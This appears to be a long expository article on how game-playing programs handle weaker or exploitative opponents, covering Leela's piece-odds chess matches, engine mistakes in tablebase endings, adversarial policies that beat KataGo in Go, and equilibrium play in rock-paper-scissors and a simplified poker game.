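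A program can limit the risk by keeping several models of its opponent and giving each a probability. The Chessprogramming Wiki credits this method, called probabilistic opponent-model search, to Jeroen Donkers, Jos Uiterwijk and Jaap van den Herik, who published it in 2000. The program averages over the models, so a trap that works against only one unlikely kind of opponent has little influence on its choice of move. Haworth notes that the models could be players with different values of c, with Bayes' rule used to update their probabilities during the game. If one of the models is a perfect player, the program also takes into account what it would lose if the opponent refuted its gamble.

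## How large a disadvantage can greater skill overcome?

Chess players of unequal strength often even out their games by giving odds, meaning the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Starting a rook down is almost certainly a loss in theory, although nobody has proved it, so the stronger player can draw or win only if the opponent blunders. Odds games therefore measure how far greater skill can make up for a bad start. One family of programs has played more than a million odds games against people.

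### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post from 2023, asked how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before an ordinary club player could beat it. titotal's own rating is about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish 14's is an estimated 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. The opponent was the strongest computer setting on Lichess.

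| Stockfish plays without | Games | Result for titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| A rook | About 50 | 1 win (about 2%) |
| A knight | A few | All lost |

titotal tried to avoid gross errors and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, titotal began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish then has few pieces left with which to set traps.

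Rook odds were much harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, though the two handicaps differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so in the opening titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, titotal had usually lost most of the lead.

Two wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the result for two bishops is weak evidence. The queen-odds result is more reliable, and titotal still won easily when Stockfish searched deeper.

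However, Stockfish is not designed to give odds. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor assumption when only the opponent's mistakes can save it. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, describes a position where one move gives up a rook and another allows a brilliant forced checkmate. An ordinary engine gives up the rook, because checkmate ends the game. But Kaufman compares giving up the rook to resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might be better than an engine at giving odds, since a person can choose traps that suit the opponent.

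### Programs built to give odds

Since early 2024, volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero to play without some of its pieces. Most of the results and estimates below come from Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that he runs the programs on his home computers, writes their opening book, tunes their settings, tests new versions and helps pay for training. He is therefore not a neutral judge, though anyone can look up the games on Lichess.

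Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt. The neural network estimates a position's chances of a win, draw or loss between equal players, and contempt converts these estimates into the chances of a player much stronger than the opponent. Every position a knight down may look lost between equal players, but with contempt the program gives complicated positions better chances than simple ones and so chooses them. A configuration in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* sets the assumed advantage at 450 Elo points.

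The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. The program often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece.

Contempt worked less well with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network played especially badly without bishops and neglected its pawn weaknesses as if the bishops were still there to cover them.

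The developers then trained new networks for odds games. They had Leela play with missing pieces against networks that imitate people, including versions of Maia, with each always playing the same colour. The new network therefore learned to predict strong play from one colour and human play from the other. Kaufman says this took 100,000 to 500,000 games per network, instead of millions, because the developers started from a strong existing network rather than from scratch.

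Two matches at knight odds suggest how much the training helped. In March 2024, grandmaster David Navara beat the version that relied on contempt 7 to 3. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with nearly the same rating, lost 4½ to 9½ to a version with a specialised network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara scored 4½ out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10 in the games that allowed each player three minutes plus two seconds per move. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 430 points, but with so few games the real improvement could easily be a couple of hundred points smaller or larger.

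### Why deeper search made Leela worse

Even with the new networks, letting the odds programs examine more positions per move improved their results only up to a point, after which the results got worse. At queen odds, the best limit was only around 800 positions, or nodes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains why and describes a remedy that the Leela odds programs adopted in February 2025.

Leela builds its search tree one visit at a time. At each position in the tree, it picks the move with the highest value of

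Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of earlier visits to the move, for the player whose turn it is. P is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second makes sure that the search also tries promising moves with few visits.

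Search-contempt changes this procedure only for the opponent's turns:

1. On its own turns, Leela always uses the ordinary rule.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also uses the ordinary rule until that position has had a set number of visits.
3. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. On every later visit, it picks one of the replies at random according to these shares, even if the search has since shown that the reply is a mistake.
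5. When it has used up its visits, Leela plays the move that it visited most often from the current position.

Suppose the limit is ten visits and one of Leela's moves sets a trap. The opponent's natural capture gets six visits and leaves Leela with an 80% chance of winning. A cautious reply gets three visits and leaves Leela with a 50% chance, and the refutation gets one visit and leaves a 5% chance. Weighted by visits, Leela's average chance of winning after setting the trap is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 63.5%. Leela could instead make a quiet move that wins 20% of the time.

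Ordinary search keeps shifting its visits towards the opponent's best reply. After a thousand visits, 950 might have gone to the refutation, 30 to the capture and 20 to the cautious reply, which brings the average down to about 8%. Leela then plays the quiet move instead of setting the trap. With only ten visits it would have set the trap, but it would have done little to work out how to continue after the capture.

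Search-contempt keeps the value at 63.5% if the estimates after each reply do not change. It also uses most of its remaining visits to look for ways to exploit the opponent's likely mistakes. In effect, it is a form of opponent-model search that models the opponent as Leela with a much shorter search.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
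|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If these percentages are treated as expected scores, the best result with search-contempt is about 370 Elo points above the best with ordinary search. Joshi puts the gain against people online at only about 150 points. The frozen replies may model his test opponent better than they model a person.

A low limit also causes blunders, because the search may freeze the opponent's replies before finding an obvious refutation. Kolby Mcgowan, another contributor, explains in the discussion of the million games that newer versions split the visits between ordinary search and the frozen replies, relying more on the frozen replies as the search goes on. He says the search still eventually finds the refutations of its own tricks and stops trying them.

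Leela's odds play includes sound strategy as well as tricks. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), a forum user suggests that the program's style would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman replies that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. titotal used the same arithmetic when ahead against Stockfish, which allowed the kind of exchanges that Leela tries to prevent.

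### Results against strong players

The table lists the main matches. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. These limits matter mainly for the human player, because Leela moves quickly even when its opponent has hours.

| Date | Opponent | Leela plays without | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | 3+2 and slower | 3 of 10 |
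| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | A knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | 3+2 and slower | 9½ of 14 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | A knight | 60+30 | 3½ of 8 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3+2 | 9½ of 14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | A rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | A queen, for a knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 |

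*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares the unofficial match against Lenderman with three earlier matches in which grandmasters faced the engine Komodo Dragon at knight odds. Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

Benjamin, a former US champion, was 60 years old and rated 2473 when he beat Leela at a classical (slow tournament) time limit. The Vietnamese news site VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes the course of the match. He won the first two games by setting up closed, symmetrical pawn positions, which engines have long handled badly. Of the remaining six, he lost one by overlooking a move and drew five. In three of the draws he had a clear advantage but settled for repetition. Near the end of the match, Leela could have forced a draw but played a weaker move that kept winning chances.

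Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost the knight-odds match 14–2, a score The Spectator also reported. Kaufman notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that this was a comparatively good result. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a single win. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game.

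### The Jerusalem event

The best evidence from slow games comes from 29 November 2025, when players at a Jerusalem chess club faced the program Leela on Lichess. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the players sat together in one place, which ruled out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela played without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166.

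This corresponds to a performance rating of 2321, meaning that a player with that rating would be expected to score half the points against Leela. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 2220 to 2460. The true figure may be towards the upper end, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. Leela's performance rating against players rated at least 2150 was higher, at 2417, possibly because Leela allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players took the draw, while stronger ones played on and sometimes lost.

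Leela's wins mostly came from complicated tactics. Kaufman says masters can usually work these out given enough time, but the positions stayed so difficult that the players eventually overlooked something or ran short of time. The players who beat Leela simplified into a winning endgame.

Lichess rates the accuracy of a player's moves by using Stockfish to estimate how much each move reduces the player's chance of winning. Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. This doesn't necessarily mean that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play, because a player who stays far ahead for the whole game can make small errors that barely change the estimated chance of winning and still get a high score.

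Leela played only a few games at other handicaps. It won both games at knight odds, one of them against the strongest player in the field, an International Master rated 2463. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three and lost one, though one of the draws was due to a computer crash.

### Queen for knight

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

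More than 400 further games were played before Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz chess, won the prize with 20 points to Leela's 14. On his first day, he lost more games than he won. The next best result at this time limit was 25 to 32, by International Master Felix Xie. Two others scored around 30%, and everyone else scored much lower. Leela's performance corresponded to a FIDE rating of about 2600.

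Leela often aimed for closed positions, in which the opponent could make progress only by giving back material. Some players failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead. Players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. In a game of that length, the added second per move gives a player about 250 seconds in total instead of 180.

Kaufman then announced a similar prize for two-knight odds, starting on 21 March, this time with no added seconds. He considers two knights a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight. Shortly before the announcement, International Master Kacper Drozdowski had convincingly won test games at two-knight odds, which he had failed to do at queen for knight.

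### How much thinking time matters

Kaufman estimates that a match at 90+30 would be even at a rating of about 2600 for knight odds, 2400 for rook odds and closer to 2000 for two-knight odds. He would add about 100 points for games with 45 minutes instead of 90, and another 100 if the pieces start in shuffled positions. For queen-for-knight odds in blitz, he puts the break-even point at a Lichess rating of about 2800. Strong players' Lichess ratings are a couple of hundred points higher than their FIDE ratings.

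The estimate for knight odds has the least support from Jerusalem, where only two games were played at those odds. The Benjamin match provides a rough check. Leela scored 3½ out of 8, a performance rating of about 2430, before search-contempt was added. Adding Joshi's 150 points for search-contempt gives 2580, which is close to Kaufman's figure, but eight games leave a wide margin of error.

In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objects that fast games prove nothing, because anyone can make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman agrees that Leela's performance rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games. But he argues that a strong grandmaster playing 3+1 makes about as many mistakes as a player rated 2200 at 30+10. On this view, a blitz result still measures what Leela can do against a certain level of play. Slow matches are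 also harder to organise, and cheating is harder to detect in them.

Kaufman used Leela's results in Jerusalem to estimate how much slow play helps the human player. In 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2, Leela had a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in Jerusalem was 2321, so he concludes that slow play is worth about 600 points to the human, compared with the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. This may be too high, because Leela did better against the stronger players in Jerusalem. The gap is about 490 points, no larger than usual, if we count only the Jerusalem games against players rated at least 2150.

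Kaufman also thinks that Nakamura and Leela would be about evenly matched at knight odds with a time limit of 10+5. Nakamura's score of 2 out of 16 at 3+2 corresponds to a deficit of 338 rating points, which the extra time would have to make up. In a 40-move game, 10+5 gives a player about three times as long as 3+2, and 90+30 gives about 25 times as long. If going from 3+2 to 90+30 were worth 600 points and each doubling of time were worth the same, 10+5 would gain Nakamura only about 210. Kaufman's estimate could still be right if the first few extra minutes help most.

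### What is a piece worth in rating points?

Leela's developers use a rule of thumb that each additional point of material the program gives up lowers its performance by about 70 Elo points. They count a queen as 9 points, a pair of bishops as 7, a rook as 4.6 and a knight as 3. Playing Black instead of White lowers its performance by about another 100 Elo points.

Nakamura's two matches fit this rule reasonably well. Moving from knight odds to rook odds should have helped him by 1.6 × 70 = 112 points. He also had White in 8 of the 14 rook-odds games, which should have added about 57 points. The expected gain was therefore 169 points, and his results improved by the equivalent of about 208. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Kaufman now thinks the usual piece values apply only to endgames, and at the start of the game a rook is worth about 4, a knight 3 and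 a queen 8.

The rule does not work for the first piece. It would make a knight worth only about 210 points, but VnExpress puts Leela's rating without a handicap at over 3600, and Kaufman's break-even rating at knight odds is 2600, so giving up the first knight lowers Leela's effective rating by about 1,000 points. This figure is rough because engines and people rarely play each other on equal terms, which makes their ratings hard to compare.

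The likely reason is that a piece matters less when the player who receives it is weaker. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the rating gap that a knight makes up for, which he based largely on games with his students:

| Rating of the player who receives a knight | Rating gap that it makes up for |
|---|---|
| About 2400 | 1,000 |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 |

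As Leela gives up more pieces, its evenly matched opponents get weaker, and each extra point of material helps them less.

The more often players lose pieces, the less a starting advantage in material matters. Suppose, as a simple model, that two equally skilled players blunder away knights at random, that whoever has more pieces at the end wins, and that one of them starts with an extra knight. If each player loses a knight once every four games on average, the extra knight gives an expected score of 90%, equivalent to a lead of about 380 Elo points. If each loses four knights per game on average, the expected score is only 64%, or about 100 points. For the same reason, titotal often lost as a child to their father, a much stronger player who started without his queen.

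The value of a piece also depends on how the stronger side plays. titotal calculated that an 1100-rated player facing Stockfish without its queen scored as well as someone rated about 3900 would in a normal game, a gain of 2,800 points. By late 2025, people needed nearly the strength of an International Master, or about 2400, to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. If Leela is rated 3600 without a handicap, a queen is worth only about 1,200 points against it. Time pressure explains part of the difference, and ten games against Stockfish give only a rough estimate, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

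### What a million public games can show

By 6 December 2025, the Leela odds programs had played 1,002,197 games on Lichess, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. That is far more games than in all the matches combined, but the players chose their handicaps and when to stop.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts part of these games by handicap, time limit and the player's rating. People win less often in the data than the author's experience would suggest, and the author suggests two reasons. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or move to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing carry on. Many also copy Leela's speed and play worse than they would against a person. A reader added that people may resign too easily, since the games don't affect their ratings and a rematch is always available. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple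 of hundred points.

Some groups are also unrepresentative. One user played more than a thousand games, which produced a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499.

Practice can bias the figures in the other direction. Another reader played about 70 games at queen odds, losing the first few and continuing until he had scored more than half of the points. Xiong said that his many earlier bullet games at queen odds had helped him in the prize challenge. These players had learned to play against one particular program, so their results overstate how well others with the same rating would do on their first attempt.

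With a large enough handicap, even a beginner can win. One reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, needed nine attempts and about 40 minutes to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. After a few more pieces were exchanged, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger before moving.

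## Are superhuman programs perfect, and can weaker players beat them?

Leela can give a grandmaster a knight and still win most of their blitz games. This is evidence that grandmasters blunder, but it doesn't show how often Leela does. A program can be superhuman, meaning it plays better than every person, without being perfect, meaning it never blunders. Tablebases can measure how far a program is from perfect play, at least in chess endings, but ratings cannot.

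### Engine errors in chess endings

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela's choice of move in 20.7 million positions from nine endings with three or four pieces. As in the study of human blunders, a move counted as a mistake only if it worsened the game-theoretic value. The tests used a strong network and an early one updated only 60 times since starting from random play.

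| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With this small search, the strong network made a mistake in about one in 29,000 positions, and never with only three pieces on the board. At that rate, it would play 99.9% of 40-move games without a mistake. But these are among the simplest positions in chess, and a few mistakes remained even with 1,600 visits.

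The network alone did worst in rare kinds of position. In queen against rook, the ending that Browne played against Belle, only 3.4% of the test positions were draws. The strong network made mistakes in 2% of those drawn positions, but in only 0.15% of the won ones. This is probably because such draws seldom came up in Leela's training games, although Haque and colleagues did not count them. Adding search corrected every mistake in this ending except some where the win or loss was more than a few moves away.

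A little search can also lead Leela to choose a worse move. In one position, its network without search ranked a winning pawn move first. With up to 1,600 visits, Leela switched to a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the resulting position. From about 2,700 visits on, Leela played the pawn move again. In another position, it needed about 12,000 visits to find a win.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, added Stockfish and some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 1.47% of won positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn ones, while the rates for Leela's network were 1.32% and 1.07%. Bishop and knight against a pawn was especially hard, and Stockfish lost 7.5% of the drawn positions in that ending. When the researchers repeated four sets of positions with a 400-node search, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

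Stockfish's network missed some wins that look easy to a person. In positions with a queen and rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of those where the network missed a win, compared with 57.5% of those where it chose correctly. Capturing the pawn would usually leave the opponent with only a king, and people rarely miss that chance.

These figures overstate how badly the engines play in practice. Stockfish relies on deep search, and Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below full strength. In a real game, an engine can look these endings up in a tablebase. The engines' error rates are mainly useful as a hint about positions with more pieces, where nobody can count the mistakes because no tablebase exists.

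Networks make mistakes even in trivial games. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero plays tic-tac-toe optimally with search, but not with its network alone. Search corrects nearly all of the network's mistakes in tic-tac-toe and small chess endings, but researchers found a kind of mistake in Go that it does not correct.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that it is superhuman with more than 128 visits per move, and over 600 rating points above the best human player with 512. They trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, but ordinary amateurs can beat the adversary.

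The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.
2. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This is opponent-model search with an unusually good model.
3. It first faced early versions of KataGo without search. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched up to 131,072 visits per move.

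The first adversary won by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing while apparently far ahead. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game, and it had more points under the computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost every game. They repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a second adversary that won by a different method.

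In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary begins with a small group that looks dead inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, and finally captures the whole ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

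More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions that KataGo had lost at a million visits, went back to its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

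A score of 97% would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo by the Elo formula. Yet one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the adversary, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on an online Go server. KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single number per player can describe these results. The same is true of the perfect player who only draws.

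People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server. He also won when he gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones at the start. Unlike in the chess odds games, the weaker player gave the handicap here. A human professional with nine extra stones would practically never lose to anyone.

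Pelrine still needed skill, because he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games in training started from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo beat it in 94% of games even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the patched networks, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

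*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, with more than twice as much of it as before. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original design might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings.

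New adversaries beat all three. The table gives their win rates, including the earlier result from May 2023 and a figure for 65,536 visits from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
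| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries from earlier rounds. The new attacks still used rings, but changed their size or the shape of the group inside. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle the earlier examples without learning the general rule.

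One adversary exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the superko rule then stopped it from recapturing. This "gift attack" beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

The transformer played at about the level of top professionals, so its losses suggest that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter a ring attack, because neither side has learned to attempt one.

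*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) supports this suspicion with results from two smaller games. Kong and colleagues trained small programs in AlphaZero's style and checked their moves with exact solvers. One game was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid, together with all squares below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the program found a winning move on only 47% of the turns when there was one, and it made mistakes in every one of its 60 games. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the program played all 60 games perfectly, so the network was able to learn the right moves even though it had not learned them from self-play.

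In Connect Four, the ordinary program agreed with the solver on 79% of moves, and again none of its 60 games was free of error. Some of these errors may be moves that still win but take longer, since the solver scores slow wins lower. Adding the solver's answers raised agreement to 85% but still produced no perfect game. Small programs are weak evidence about the strongest ones, which train for far longer.

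### Why strength does not rule out a weakness

A strategy's exploitability is how much a best response could win against it beyond the value of the game. Researchers can calculate this for some small games, but in Go they can only set a lower bound, by finding an opponent that beats the strategy. If each side plays both colours equally often, two perfect Go players would split their games. The adversary's 97% win rate therefore means that a best response to KataGo at 4,096 visits gains at least 0.47 points per game, out of a possible 0.5.

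A player's rating depends on its average results against the opponents it meets, while its exploitability depends on how it does against the opponent best able to beat it. A program might play perfectly except in one rare position, where it resigns. If ordinary opponents reach that position once in a million games, the program's rating will barely drop, but an opponent who can force the position will win every time.

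A perfect player that picks drawing moves at random may score barely half against grandmasters, but if chess is a draw, no opponent can exploit it.

To be safe against every opponent, a player must never let the result fall below the value of the starting position. A weak solution guarantees this, so its exploitability is zero even if it misses some wins. The proof for checkers provides this guarantee, which no amount of success against people or other programs can provide.

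This makes Regan's estimate for perfect chess less reliable. He assumed that a slightly randomised Stockfish would score at least 0.25 against any opponent, but KataGo, which was just as dominant in Go, scored about 0.03 against the adversary. Chess programs may be harder to exploit, since a player can make small errors and still draw. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest trying the same attack in other games.

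### What it took to find the weakness

The adversary won with a beginner's grasp of Go, but finding its method took a great deal of computation. Training took about a million games and the equivalent of about six years on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. This was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, although an earlier version of the adversary that used 7.6% already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The adversary's designers could also run KataGo's network on any position, and KataGo did not change during the training.

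Human opponents rarely have such advantages. Many people had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the weakness. Someone who plays a single game against an unfamiliar superhuman program, with no copy to practise on, has little chance of finding such a weakness.

Once somebody has found a weakness, others can exploit it with much less effort. Pelrine needed only the game records to do so. Other players have since beaten several Go programs in the same way, including FineArt, whose code is not public. The adversary itself did less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. In those games it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

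Searching for weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations a program handles badly and does not need to train an opponent to do so. To exploit such a situation, a player must also be able to bring it about.

Defenders can force attackers to use more computation. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the nine-round version of KataGo, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist known attacks also takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

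## What does perfect play achieve when information is hidden?

KataGo lost to its adversary because it misjudged positions that both players could see. When information is hidden, a player can lose just by being predictable. In Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, both players therefore have to randomise.

When information is hidden, perfect play means choosing moves with set probabilities instead of playing fixed moves, and it guarantees an average result instead of a definite one. The guarantee holds against every opponent, but perfect play may gain nothing from an opponent's mistakes.

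### The minimax theorem

Suppose that one player in Matching Pennies has to announce a strategy, and the opponent replies after hearing it. A player who announces "heads" loses. A player who announces "I will toss my coin" gives away nothing useful, and breaks even on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies: if players may randomise, having to announce a strategy is no disadvantage. In symbols,

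max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v.

Here x and y are the players' strategies, and u is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows x, and the middle is what the first player gets when the opponent has to announce y instead. Both equal v, the value of the game. Without randomisation, they would be −1 and 1 respectively in Matching Pennies.

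An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. If both players use one, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of a strategy x is v − min_y u(x, y), where v is the value of the game and u(x, y) is the expected payoff of x against an opponent's strategy y. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

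In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third. The best response is to play paper, which wins every round. But always playing paper has the maximum exploitability, one point per round, because the opponent can switch to scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy breaks even against every opponent, so it gains nothing from their mistakes. In a drawn chess position, by contrast, a perfect player benefits from every blunder. Human rock-paper-scissors players, however, do take advantage of each other's habits. Brockbank and Vul's *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* found strong evidence that people in pairs that played 300 rounds exploited patterns in their opponents' play.

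### Which mistakes cost something?

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. A small betting game simplified from the three-card poker that Harold Kuhn published in 1950 is more typical.

Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ben always holds a queen. Ann gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding a second chip. If he calls, the higher card wins the pot.

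Ann should always bet with a king. Suppose she also bluffs with a fraction b of her jacks, and Ben calls a fraction c of her bets. A king then wins her 1 + c chips on average. A bluff wins 1 chip if Ben folds and loses 2 if he calls, for an average of 1 − 3c, and a jack that she checks loses 1. Her average over all hands is

½ [(1 + c) + b(1 − 3c) − (1 − b)] = ½ (c + 2b − 3bc).

If b is 1/3, the terms with c cancel, and Ann wins 1/3 of a chip per hand however often Ben calls. If c is 2/3, the terms with b cancel, and she wins the same amount however often she bluffs. These values of b and c are the equilibrium strategies, and the game is worth 1/3 of a chip to Ann.

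The table shows how much the other player gains from various mistakes, in chips per hand.

| Mistake | Gain with the equilibrium strategy | Gain with a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Ben always calls | 0 | 1/6 (Ann never bluffs) |
| Ben always folds | 0 | 2/3 (Ann always bluffs) |
| Ann never bluffs | 0 | 1/3 (Ben always folds) |
| Ann always bluffs | 0 | 1/3 (Ben always calls) |
| Ann checks her kings and bluffs with a third of her jacks | 1/3 | 1/2 (Ben always calls) |

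Against Ben's equilibrium strategy, Ann loses 1 chip on average whether she bluffs with a jack or checks it, so it doesn't matter how often she does either. But checking a king wins her only 1 chip, while betting it would win 5/3 on average. Ben profits from that mistake without knowing anything about Ann.

An equilibrium strategy therefore gains when opponents make moves that are bad in themselves, but not when they make sound moves too often or too rarely, and real poker players often make both kinds of mistake.

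### Solving limit hold'em

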